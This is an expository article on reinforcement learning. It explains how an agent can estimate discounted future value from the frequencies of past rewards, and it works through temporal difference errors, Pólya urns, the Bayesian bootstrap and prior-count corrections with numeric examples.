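# Estimating future rewards from the frequencies of past rewards

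## Histories, rewards and discounted value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learners which act, receive rewards and try to collect as much reward as they can. Such a learner needs to forecast its future rewards, but sometimes it has only a list of the rewards it has received so far and no description of the mechanism that produces them. One simple method is to assume that each past outcome will recur as often as it has so far. Stating this method exactly, and then judging it, requires a precise definition of the value of future rewards.

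### The cycle of action, observation and reward

The learner, usually called an agent, interacts with its environment in rounds. In round t it chooses an action aₜ, then receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, which is a single number. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

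*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes a smaller case that is easier to calculate with, a service station with room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. In every round the learner chooses between fast and slow service. Fast service costs $0.50 per round while a customer is there, and always finishes within the round. Slow service is free, but has a 50% chance of finishing in each round. The learner observes arrivals and departures, and its reward is the round's profit.

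The history h is the list of all actions, observations and rewards up to the present round t:

h = a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₜoₜrₜ

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Some authors also allow a policy to assign probabilities to several actions. The environment fixes the probability of each observation and reward that might follow every history and action. Together, a policy and an environment determine how likely any continuation of a history is.

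Much of the field uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and the current action. The service station does not fit this model. In the version that Dong and colleagues simulate, the arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, because slow service damages the station's reputation. Two stations with one customer each at the pump can look the same now but have quite different prospects. Only their past records distinguish them, so the value of future rewards has to be a function of the whole history.

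### True value

When a learner has no fixed end date, the value of its future is usually measured by a weighted sum of rewards in which later rewards count less. Without the weights, a station that earns 50 cents a round and a station that earns 10 cents a round would both have an infinite total, so the totals could not rank them. A reward's weight is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. The next reward has weight 1, the one after it γ, the third γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, and they fall to about 0.35 by the eleventh reward. The weighted sum is finite as long as the rewards stay within fixed bounds.

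The true value V of a history, under a given policy, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

V(h) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + … | h ]

E denotes an expectation, here an average over all possible continuations of h, each weighted by its actual probability given the environment and the policy.

Suppose the service station has a long record of fast service and a policy of serving fast in every round. A new customer arrives as soon as the last one leaves, so the profit is a steady 50 cents per round. At γ = 0.9, the true value is 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = $5. If the policy and environment are the same but one of the last twelve customers in the history had a long wait, the true value is below $5, because fewer customers come until enough quick jobs have pushed the slow one off the record.

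True value also has a recursive form, the Bellman equation. The value of a history equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the history one round later. For the well-run station, this gives 0.50 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.

### The sum of the weights

How large a value can get depends on the sum of all the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying every term by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So γS = S − 1, and therefore

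S = 1/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, the weights sum to 10, so a reward of 0.5 in every round has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the station's value. Adding one point to every future reward raises the value of every history by 10.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many rounds ahead matter. The measure is rough because the weights never reach zero. The first n weights sum to (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), so the next n rounds carry a share 1−γⁿ of the total weight. For γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 rounds, which carry about 65% of the total weight, and later rounds carry the other 35%.

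| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Share of the weight within the horizon | Rounds needed to cover 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | 4,603 |

We can also picture the horizon by replacing discounting with a chance that the process stops. The next round is certain to take place, and after each round the process ends with probability 1−γ. The probability that a given reward arrives then equals its discount weight, and the expected number of remaining rounds is 1/(1−γ). A learner with γ = 0.9 therefore values the future as if it had ten rounds left on average.

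Two conventions in the literature differ from those used here. Leike defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of rounds after which at most a fraction ε of the weight remains. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance ε of 1% gives 44 rounds, and reducing the horizon to 10 rounds takes a tolerance of about 35%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, multiply the discounted sum by 1−γ so that values fall in the same range as single rewards. On their scale, the station's future is worth 0.5 instead of 5. Dividing their values by 1−γ recovers the discounted sum.

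This scheme is called geometric discounting. Because γ is constant, the horizon is the same in every round, and the same factor 1/(1−γ) applies whatever the length of the history. Leike also considers power discounting, under which the horizon for a fixed tolerance grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds already past, so a learner looks further ahead in later rounds.

### Value estimates

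The expectation in the definition of true value uses the environment's probabilities, so only someone who knows the environment can calculate it. A learner typically does not know the environment, but it can estimate the value. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) strictly distinguishes true value from estimated value. It treats a learner as a policy together with a value function estimator, which maps histories to estimated values.

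That definition does not require the estimates to be accurate, or specify how to obtain accurate ones. A rule that returns zero for every history satisfies it. So does a rule that always returns a number below the worst reward times the effective horizon, which Daswani and Leike use as an example of a learner so pessimistic that it is pleasantly surprised in every round.

One way to estimate the expected discounted value is to use a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to future rewards given the history so far. The learner uses these probabilities in place of the environment's unknown ones. For each future round, it multiplies each possible reward by its forecast probability and adds the products to get that round's expected reward. It then multiplies each round's expected reward by the round's discount weight and adds up the results.

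Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, and the learner forecasts a 1 with probability 0.8 in the next round and 0.5 in each round after that. At γ = 0.9, the next round contributes 0.8. The weights of the later rounds sum to 9, so those rounds contribute 4.5, and the value estimate is 5.3.

This sum depends only on the expected reward of each round. A learner that forecasts a reward of exactly 0.5 in every round therefore arrives at the same estimate as one that forecasts a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The estimate also does not depend on whether the forecast treats the rounds as independent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The arithmetic is simplest when the expected reward is the same in every future round, as it is under the frequency rule. This rule uses the shares of past outcomes as the probabilities for all future rounds, so its estimate is the average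 past reward times the effective horizon.

Conversely, for any estimate there is some forecast that would have produced it. For example, a learner would get an estimate of 5 at γ = 0.9 by forecasting a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. Daswani and Leike also make this point, but add that the notion only really makes sense for learners that build a model of their environment. The reconstructed forecast may not correspond to anything in how the learner actually works.

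Kim and Lee's learner does not use a model of its environment. It forecasts its own discounted return, cut off after a fixed number of rounds and rounded down to a grid, and uses the mean of that forecast to estimate an action's value. The reward of a round is available immediately, but the return from that round is available only after all the rounds that contribute to it have passed. The most recent returns are therefore always missing from the data, and Kim and Lee have to space out the returns used for each prediction so that all of them are complete.

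Leike proved that if a predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones as the history grows, then its value estimates converge, with probability 1, to the true value of the policy the learner is following. With geometric discounting, the predictor's errors over any fixed number of rounds ahead only need to shrink to zero as the history grows. As the table shows, at γ = 0.9 only 1% of the weight lies more than 44 rounds ahead. So if rewards stay between 0 and 1, two forecasts that agree on the next 44 rounds can differ by at most about 0.1 in their value estimates, on a scale from 0 to 10.

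The guarantee covers only the policy that the learner follows. A station that has always served slowly can learn to predict its slow-service income perfectly without learning that fast service would earn it 50 cents a round. Dong and colleagues describe such a learner. It starts with slow service, estimates the arrival rate from the resulting data without experimenting, assumes this rate will stay the same, and never switches to fast service.

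### Where the frequency rule comes from

Daswani and Leike proposed a definition of happiness that depends on what a learner expects. To compare it with people's reported happiness, they had to assume something about how people value a history. They wrote down the frequency rule for this purpose, not as a good method of forecasting. They call it "a very simple model" and describe it in a few lines of an appendix.

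The idea behind it is centuries older. In *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli imagined three hundred people of the same age and build as a man named Titius, two hundred of whom had died within ten years. He wrote that one could safely conclude there were twice as many cases in which Titius would die within the decade as cases in which he would survive it. Bernoulli called the method "neither new nor uncommon", pointing to a similar recommendation in the Port-Royal *Logic* of the previous century and remarking that everyone does the same in daily life. David Hume, in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), traced the practice to custom, which leads people to transfer the past to the future. When the past has been uniform, they fully expect the same again, and when similar causes have had different effects, they take all of those effects into account when judging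 what is probable.

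## Calculating the estimate from past rewards

In this example, a learner has received rewards of 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0 over five rounds and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The frequency rule calculates a value from these rewards in five steps.

1. Count how often each reward has occurred. Here 0 occurred twice, 1 once and 2 twice.
2. Divide each count by the number of rounds, t. With t = 5, the shares are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5.
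3. Use these shares as the probabilities of the same rewards in every future round.
4. Take the mean of this forecast: 0 × 2/5 + 1 × 1/5 + 2 × 2/5 = 1.
5. Multiply the mean by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). This gives 1 × 10 = 10.

Statisticians call the set of shares from step 2 the empirical distribution. Its mean always equals m, the ordinary average of the rewards so far, so someone who only wants the value can skip the counting and divide the total reward of 5 by the 5 rounds to get 1. Counting also yields other information, such as a probability of 2/5 that the next reward is 0.

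### The two formulas

Daswani and Leike express the first three steps in one formula:

ρ(rₙ | h) = #{k ≤ t : rₖ = rₙ} / t, for every n > t

Here ρ is the probability that the learner assigns to a reward rₙ in a future round n, and # stands for the number of past rounds k that had the same reward. Their second formula gives the value:

V̂(h) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ) / (t(1−γ))

The hat on V̂ marks it as an estimate. The first step from the first formula to the second is to calculate the expected reward in a single future round. A reward x that has occurred c times has probability c/t, so it contributes cx/t to this expectation. Its c occurrences contribute cx to the sum of past rewards, so adding cx/t over all the different rewards gives that sum divided by t, which is m.

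Every future round has this same expected reward, and the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so the estimate is

V̂(h) = m/(1−γ)

Writing m out as a sum divided by t gives the second formula. It also works for negative and fractional rewards. If no reward has occurred twice, each has a share of 1/t.

We can also read the formula as an average of simpler forecasts, each of which assumes that one past reward will repeat in every future round. A reward of 2 in every round would be worth 20, a reward of 1 would be worth 10, and a reward of 0 would be worth nothing. The five past rewards therefore give forecasts of 20, 0, 10, 20 and 0, which average 10.

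*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) puts values on the same scale as single rewards, as Kim and Lee do. On this scale, the frequency estimate is just m.

### Adding a new reward

Suppose the sixth reward is 4. The sum rises to 9, the average to 9/6 = 1.5 and the estimate to 15.

The learner does not have to go back through its record to work this out. If m is the average of t rewards, their sum is tm, so after a new reward r the average is

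(tm + r)/(t+1) = m + (r−m)/(t+1)

In the example, the updated estimate is 1 + (4−1)/6 = 1.5. The learner needs to store only m and t, however long the history becomes. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, derives the same update for a teacher who predicts a student's next grade from the average of the earlier ones.

A running average is also the simplest way to estimate the long-run average reward λ, the expected reward per round under a fixed policy over unlimited time. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with an adjustable step size in place of 1/(t+1), which can give recent rewards more weight.

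They tested it on a row of seven states in which the learner moves left or right with equal probability. Stepping off the right end earns 7 and stepping off the left end earns 1. Either step returns the learner to the middle, and all other moves earn nothing. The long-run average reward is 0.25, and in runs of 50,000 rounds the running average was close to that. An average of 0.25 gives a frequency estimate of 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99.

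### The temporal difference error

When a reward arrives, the learner can compare what it now has with what it expected. The temporal difference error is the reward just received, plus γ times the new value estimate, minus the old value estimate. In the example, it is 4 + 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 7.5.

For the frequency estimate, the old value is m/(1−γ) and the new one is higher by (r−m)/((1−γ)(t+1)). The error is therefore

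r + γm/(1−γ) + γ(r−m)/((1−γ)(t+1)) − m/(1−γ)

The two terms in m/(1−γ) combine to −m, which leaves

(r−m) + γ(r−m)/((1−γ)(t+1)) = (r−m)(1 + γ/((1−γ)(t+1)))

The first part, r−m, is the immediate surprise, or the difference between the reward and its forecast. The second part, the revision, is the discounted change in the reward the learner expects from later rounds. With r = 4, m = 1 and t = 5, the surprise is 3 and the revision is 9 × 3/6 = 4.5. Daswani and Leike, who interpret the whole error as a measure of happiness, call the surprise "payout" and the change in expected future reward "good news". Their good news is the change before discounting, here 15 − 10 = 5, which is multiplied by γ in the error.

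The table follows the example from the start. The first round has no error because the rule gives no estimate before the first reward.

| Round | Reward | Average so far | Estimate | Surprise | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −2 | −9 | −11 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −1.25 | −2.25 | −3.5 |
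| 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 15 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Under this rule, the expected reward is the average so far, so a reward higher than expected always raises the forecast for every later round, and one lower than expected always reduces it.

The revision appears only because the new estimate already includes the new reward. Many learning algorithms, including the one Naik and colleagues use, calculate the error before changing their estimates. If our learner did that, both estimates would be 10 and the error would be 4 + 9 − 10 = 3, which is only the surprise. Daswani and Leike's definition applies the estimator to the longer history, so it includes the revision.

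The revision shrinks as the history grows, because one more reward changes an average of many rewards less than an average of few. The next table shows the revision after a surprise of 3.

| Rewards received, including the new one | Revision at γ = 0.9 | Revision at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 33 |
| 99 | 0.27 | 3 |
| 999 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The revision equals the surprise when the number of rewards reaches γ/(1−γ), which is one less than the effective horizon. Before that point, most of the error comes from the learner's revision of its estimate of future rewards. Afterwards, most of it comes from the surprise, and after a very long history the error is close to r−m.

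### Agreement between successive estimates

A learner should not expect its own estimate to drift in a known direction. If it were sure that tomorrow's estimate would be higher, it would already have grounds to raise today's. The frequency estimate meets this requirement. Under the learner's forecast, the expected next reward is m, so the expected surprise is zero and the expected new average is still m. The expected next reward plus γ times the expected next estimate is then

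m + γm/(1−γ) = m/(1−γ)

which is the present estimate.

After the first five rewards of the example, the learner gives a probability of 2/5 to a reward of 0, which would lower the estimate to 8.33. It gives 1/5 to a reward of 1, which would leave the estimate at 10, and 2/5 to a reward of 2, which would raise it to 11.67. The average of these three estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 10. Discounting this average by 0.9 and adding the expected reward of 1 gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

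Daswani and Leike's first formula gives probabilities for each future round but does not define how the rounds are related. If the learner assumed the rounds were independent draws with fixed and known probabilities, it would learn nothing from a new reward and have no reason to recalculate the shares.

The recalculation works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each past reward, with the reward written on it. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with a new ball that has the same number. Each draw changes the shares, just as each new reward does. But calculated before the first draw, the probability of a 2 is the same for every future draw. In the example, it is 2/5 on the first draw and 2/5 × 3/6 + 3/5 × 2/6 = 2/5 on the second. Probability theorists call this scheme Pólya's urn, after the mathematician George Pólya.

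Successive estimates can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. For example, a rule that returns 30 for every history also passes the test at γ = 0.9 if it is paired with a forecast of 3 in every round.

In the real environment, the average error is zero only if m equals the true expected next reward. Suppose the true expectation before the sixth round was 1.5, but the learner expected 1. The reward of 4 exceeded the true expectation by 2.5, which Daswani and Leike call luck. The other 0.5 of the surprise came from the learner's low expectations, which they call pessimism. The revision divides in the same proportion, so luck accounts for 6.25 of the total error of 7.5 and pessimism for 1.25. Luck averages out to zero, but pessimism disappears only as the learner's expectations improve. Daswani and Leike prove that a learner whose estimates equal the true values has an expected error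 of zero after every history.

### Rescaled and shifted rewards

The units and zero point of a reward scale are often arbitrary. If we multiply every reward by a positive number c and then add d, the average becomes cm + d and the estimate becomes

cV̂ + d/(1−γ)

Doubling the example's rewards and adding 5 gives 9, 5, 7, 9 and 5. Their average is 7 and the estimate is 70, which is 2 × 10 + 50. The sixth reward becomes 13, which raises the estimate to 80.

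The temporal difference error is now 13 + 0.9 × 80 − 70 = 15, twice the original 7.5. The added constant cancels out because it raises the reward and the expectation by the same amount. Only the multiplier c remains, so the error keeps its sign. Percentage changes in the estimate mean very little, since the same event raised the estimate by 50% on the first scale and by 14% on the second.

This assumes that the learner converts its old rewards too. If the new scale starts in round 6 and the first five rewards stay as they were, the reward of 13 is compared with an expectation of 1, and the error is 30. The old rewards continue to affect the average, making up half of the record after five rewards on the new scale and 5% after 95.

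### A fixed number of remaining rounds

Some tasks end at a known time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) defines a fixed-horizon value for such cases, the expected discounted sum of rewards over a set number of rounds. Under the frequency rule the expected reward is still m in each of them, so with n rounds left the estimate is

V̂ₙ = m(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = m(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ)

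With an average reward of m = 1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate is 1 for one remaining round, 1.9 for two, 2.71 for three and 6.51 for ten. Each estimate equals m plus γ times the estimate for one round fewer. Without discounting, the weights sum to n and the estimate is nm, which is 10 for ten remaining rounds.

A deadline also limits how much a new reward can change the estimate of future rewards. Suppose the learner has ten rounds left when it receives the reward of 4, and nine afterwards. The surprise is still 3, but the revision is only 2.76 instead of 4.5. If the reward comes in the last round, there are no future rewards to estimate, so the error equals the surprise.

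### Information that does not affect the estimate

The estimate depends only on the number of rewards and their sum, not on their order. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 both give an estimate of 10, although the first looks like an improvement and the second like a decline. Five rewards of 1 give the same estimate. The order does affect the individual errors, because each error depends on the average at the time.

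The formula does not include the learner's actions either. In the earlier row of seven states, random moves earn an average of 0.25 per round, while always moving right earns 7 every fourth round, an average of 1.75. If the learner switches to always moving right after a long period of random moves, its estimate at γ = 0.9 is still about 2.5, although it now earns seven times as much per round. The estimate rises only as rewards from the new policy accumulate.

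Observations do not affect the estimate unless they come with a change in reward. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, a passenger on a budget airline receives a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward and raises the average, but the announcement is an observation, so it does not change the frequency estimate. In another, Alice is in a trial of a drug that gives more pleasure with each use but harms its users in the long term. She does not know whether she is in the placebo group. Each increase in pleasure is evidence that she is getting the drug, so she should expect a worse future, but the frequency estimate would rise after every injection.

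Finally, the estimate does not depend on the learner's current state. Naik and colleagues illustrate the error this can cause with a process that repeatedly moves from state A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other two steps earn nothing, so the long-run average reward is 1 per step. After any number of complete cycles, the frequency estimate at γ = 0.9 is 10. The true value is 11.07 in A, just before the reward, 8.97 in B, just after it, and 9.96 in C.

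The average of these three true values is exactly 10. Across the three states, each reward counts once at full weight, once at weight γ, once at γ² and so on, so the values average λ/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues split every true value into this constant and a remainder that depends on the state. The frequency estimate has the same form as the constant, with m in place of λ, but has no term for the remainder. In the three-state cycle, the remainder hardly changes with the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the true values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so the estimate of 100 is still off by at most about one point, although the values are about ten times as large.

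## Outcomes not yet seen and the uncertainty of the estimate

After rewards of 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0, the frequency estimate at γ = 0.9 is 10. This is the mean of the learner's forecast, but the discounted sum it eventually collects could easily be 6 or 15. To estimate how much the sum is likely to vary, the learner has to decide how future rounds are related and which rewards are possible, including ones it has never received.

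### Two ways to combine the rounds

The rule gives a reward of 2 a probability of 2/5 in round six and in round seven, but it does not determine the probability of a 2 in both rounds. If the learner keeps the frequencies unchanged and treats the rounds as independent draws, that probability is 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16. In Pólya's urn, where each drawn ball is returned with another of the same colour, it is 2/5 × 3/6 = 0.20.

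Only the urn matches how the learner will update later, because after a 2 in round six the learner will raise the share of 2s to 3/6. The gap between the two answers widens for longer runs. The probability of three 2s in a row is 0.064 with frozen frequencies and 0.114 with the urn.

More generally, the probability of any sequence of rewards is the product of one-round forecasts, each made after the rewards that precede it. Applying the frequency rule after every later history therefore fixes how the rounds are related, and the product of the learner's forecasts is the probability of drawing the same sequence from the urn. The order of the draws does not change this product. For example, a 2 followed by a 0 has probability 2/5 × 2/6, and so does a 0 followed by a 2. Statisticians call such sequences exchangeable.

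Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, start from a weaker requirement, that all future outcomes have the same forecast given the history so far. Daswani and Leike's formula meets this requirement because it assigns the same distribution to every later round. Battiston and Cappello show that the outcomes still behave like an exchangeable sequence in the long run if the forecasts for the next round and the one after it differ slightly, as long as these differences have a finite expected total.

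### The Bayesian bootstrap

Statisticians use the same urn to measure how uncertain an average is. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue in *Martingale posterior distributions* that this uncertainty comes from the missing observations. A learner with a record of all future rewards would know the long-run average.

Their procedure simulates the rewards not yet seen. It draws a reward from the empirical distribution, adds it to the data, recalculates the shares and draws again, until the average barely changes. One run gives one possible long-run average, and many runs show how probable different averages are. With the empirical distribution as the forecast, this procedure is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. Rubin's version gives each past observation a random weight, with every set of weights that sums to 1 equally likely, and takes the weighted average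 without a long simulation. The two are equivalent because the simulated shares eventually settle at random weights of this kind.

Fong and colleagues contrast the urn with Bradley Efron's older bootstrap, which draws as many observations as the original data contain and never updates the shares between draws. Efron's method simulates other data sets the learner might have had, while the urn keeps the actual data and simulates later observations.

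For the five rewards in the example, the Bayesian bootstrap gives the long-run average reward a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Multiplying both by the effective horizon of 10 gives an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.7.

### The spread of the discounted sum

The discounted sum also varies because of luck in the individual rewards, and this part is present even when the learner knows the shares exactly. In the example, the variance of a single future reward, σ², is the average squared distance from the mean:

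σ² = (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8

With frozen frequencies the rounds are independent, so their variances add up. A reward with weight γᵏ contributes σ²γ²ᵏ, and the total is

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.8/0.19 = 4.21, which gives a standard deviation of 2.05.

In the urn, future rewards are also positively correlated. If the next reward is x, the expected reward in every later round moves from m to m + (x−m)/(t+1). The covariance between the next reward and any later one is therefore σ²/(t+1). Every pair of future rounds has this same covariance, because the probability of a sequence of rewards does not depend on their order. In the example, the covariance is 0.8/6 = 0.133.

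These covariances are small, but there are many of them. The square of the total weight, 1/(1−γ)² = 100, contains every product of two weights. Subtracting the squares of the single weights, 1/(1−γ²) = 5.26, leaves 94.74 for the pairs of different rounds. The pairs contribute 94.74 × 0.133 = 12.63, which raises the variance from 4.21 to 16.84 and the standard deviation from 2.05 to 4.10. In general,

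urn variance = σ²/(1−γ²) × (t + (1+γ)/(1−γ))/(t+1)

The second factor is (5 + 19)/6 = 4 in the example, so the urn's standard deviation is twice the frozen one. The factor approaches 1 as the history grows, but a learner with a long horizon needs far more data to bring it close to 1. The next table assumes that the shares stay at 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 as more rewards come in.

| Rewards so far | Frozen, γ = 0.9 | Urn, γ = 0.9 | Frozen, γ = 0.99 | Urn, γ = 0.99 |
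|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.05 | 4.10 | 6.34 | 36.97 |
| 50 | 2.05 | 2.39 | 6.34 | 14.01 |
| 500 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 6.34 | 7.49 |

At γ = 0.99, the estimate is 100. After five rewards, the learner would calculate a standard deviation of about 6 if it treated its frequencies as fixed, but its later behaviour implies a standard deviation of 37.

Uncertainty about the long-run average accounts for 13.33 (79%) of the urn's variance of 16.84, and is the only part that more data reduces. The other 3.51 comes from random variation around that average.

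### The first two rounds

At t = 0 the urn is empty, and the frequency rule gives no estimate because it divides zero by zero. After a first reward of 2, the urn holds a single ball, so every later draw is a 2. The estimate is 20, with a standard deviation of zero. The learner is therefore completely certain after one observation and becomes less certain only when a different reward arrives.

The learner's own forecast gave that different reward a probability of zero. This is a problem for Daswani and Leike's general definition of a learner's expectation, which uses a single probability distribution over whole histories. Such a distribution matches the frequency rule from the first reward onwards only if the first reward repeats forever. It then gives the history 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 a probability of zero, so conditional probabilities after that history are undefined. The urn is thus a consistent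 description of the learner from round five on, but the learner could not have arrived there by updating a belief it held before round one.

The same problem arises in survey statistics, where the Haldane prior represents having no knowledge before seeing the data. According to *Beyond objective priors for the Bayesian bootstrap analysis of survey data*, this prior leads to a proper distribution only if the sample already contains every possible distinct value. Rubin himself doubted that this assumption is reasonable, according to *Applications of the Bayesian bootstrap in finite population inference*.

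### Rewards that have not occurred yet

Suppose that each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 100, on top of the ordinary rewards. This lowers the expected reward by 0.1 per round, and therefore the true value by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99. In 100 rounds, the learner has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of never seeing the loss, in which case its estimate will not include it. The learner would need about 3,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

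If the loss occurs once in the first 100 rounds, its observed frequency is 1/100, ten times its true probability. This lowers the estimate by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99. Across many learners, the errors cancel out because most estimates are slightly too high and a few are much too low, but almost no individual learner's estimate is correct.

The seriousness of the omission depends on what the forecast is for. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, judges forecasts by relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its forecast probability. This measure is infinite if the forecast assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen. The error in the value estimate is finite and equals the probability of the missing reward, times its distance from the mean of the other rewards, times the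 effective horizon. An unseen reward of 3 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would hardly change the estimate.

When rewards vary continuously, the empirical distribution gives zero probability to every value not yet observed, as Fong and colleagues point out. The average of the past rewards can still be close to the true expected reward.

### Prior counts

A simple remedy is to add imaginary past outcomes to the real ones before calculating the shares. If d different rewards are possible and each gets α extra occurrences, the forecast probability of a reward that has occurred c times is

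(c + α)/(t + αd)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used α = 1 in his rule of succession, which he derived for two outcomes by treating every possible probability as equally likely beforehand. He applied the rule to 5,000 years of daily sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule therefore suits someone who knows the possible outcomes and nothing else about them.

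The information theorists Krichevsky and Trofimov used α = 1/2. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (Ryabko, 2008) compares this rule with Laplace's on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Laplace's rule gives another 0 probability 4/7 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives it 7/12, while the raw frequency is 3/5. Both rules also give the whole sequence a positive probability in advance, 1/60 for Laplace's and 3/256 for Krichevsky and Trofimov's. The raw frequency rule gives the sequence probability zero, because after the first 0 it assigns no probability to a 1.

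In the running example, suppose the learner knows that rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are possible. Adding one count for each raises the total count from 5 to 10 and the sum of the rewards from 5 to 15, so the average becomes 1.5 and the estimate becomes 15. Adding half a count for each instead gives an average of 10/7.5 and an estimate of 13.3. The table also includes a third choice, adding 1/d for each outcome, which statisticians associate with the actuary Wilfred Perks.

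| Added count per reward | Probability of a 3 or a 4 | Estimate | Standard deviation in the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frequency rule) | 0% | 10 | 4.10 |
| 1/5 (Perks) | 6.7% | 11.7 | 4.63 |
| 1/2 (Krichevsky–Trofimov) | 13.3% | 13.3 | 4.83 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 20% | 15 | 4.79 |

The added counts also make the learner react less strongly to new rewards. The reward of 4 in round six raised the plain frequency estimate from 10 to 15 and produced a temporal difference error of 7.5. With Laplace's counts, it raises the estimate from 15 to 17.3, and the error is 4.5.

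The counts do not have to be equal. Chorbadzhiyska, Sariev and Savov (2025), in *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences*, describe an urn that already holds a total mass θ of balls before the first draw, in whatever proportions the learner thinks likely. If m₀ is the average reward written on these first balls, the estimate becomes

V̂(h) = (θm₀ + tm)/((θ + t)(1−γ))

This estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate m₀/(1−γ), with weight θ/(θ+t), and the frequency estimate, with weight t/(θ+t). At t = 0 it equals the prior estimate, so the learner has a value to start from. In the example with rewards from 0 to 4, m₀ = 2 and the starting estimate is 20 for all three positive counts in the table.

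An argument from the Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson also supports this form of forecast over others. He assumed that the order of outcomes is irrelevant and that the probability of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of trials. Under these assumptions, a learner facing three or more possible outcomes must use prior counts of this kind, as Sariev and Savov (2023) explain in *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences*. They also show that the learner's response to the first reward determines its responses to all later ones. If it gives the first reward a weight of a₁ and its prior forecast a weight of 1 − a₁, then θ = 1/a₁ − 1. A learner that moves halfway towards its first reward has θ = 1, and after five rewards it must give them a combined weight of 5/6. The frequency rule is the extreme case a₁ = 1, in which the learner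 discards its prior forecast after the first reward.

### Choosing the counts

Which of the standard counts is best depends on the type of error being measured. Mourtada shows that when Laplace's rule is used to forecast after n observations, with d possible outcomes, its relative entropy from the truth is on average at most d/n, whatever the true probabilities are. Ryabko adds up the errors over all rounds, which corresponds to the extra bits needed to compress the sequence. For five possible outcomes and 1,000 rounds, the main terms of Ryabko's bounds are about 40 bits for Laplace's rule and 20 for the half count. Krichevsky proved that no predictor can improve on the half count's figure for every source by more than a constant.

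Mourtada shows that if a learner also wants protection against an unusually misleading sample, it should add more to each outcome's count. If there are d possible outcomes and the learner accepts a risk δ of a bad forecast, the recommended addition is the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/d. With five outcomes and a δ of one in a million, this is about 2.8 per outcome, and the guarantee requires a sample of at least 83 observations.

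These results concern the accuracy of the probabilities, but a learner estimating value has a different problem. Its estimate depends on the added counts only through θ and m₀, and an error in m₀ matters more when θ is larger. In the example, Laplace's counts give half the weight to an assumed average of 2. If rewards of 3 and 4 never come, the estimate of 15 is worse than the plain estimate of 10.

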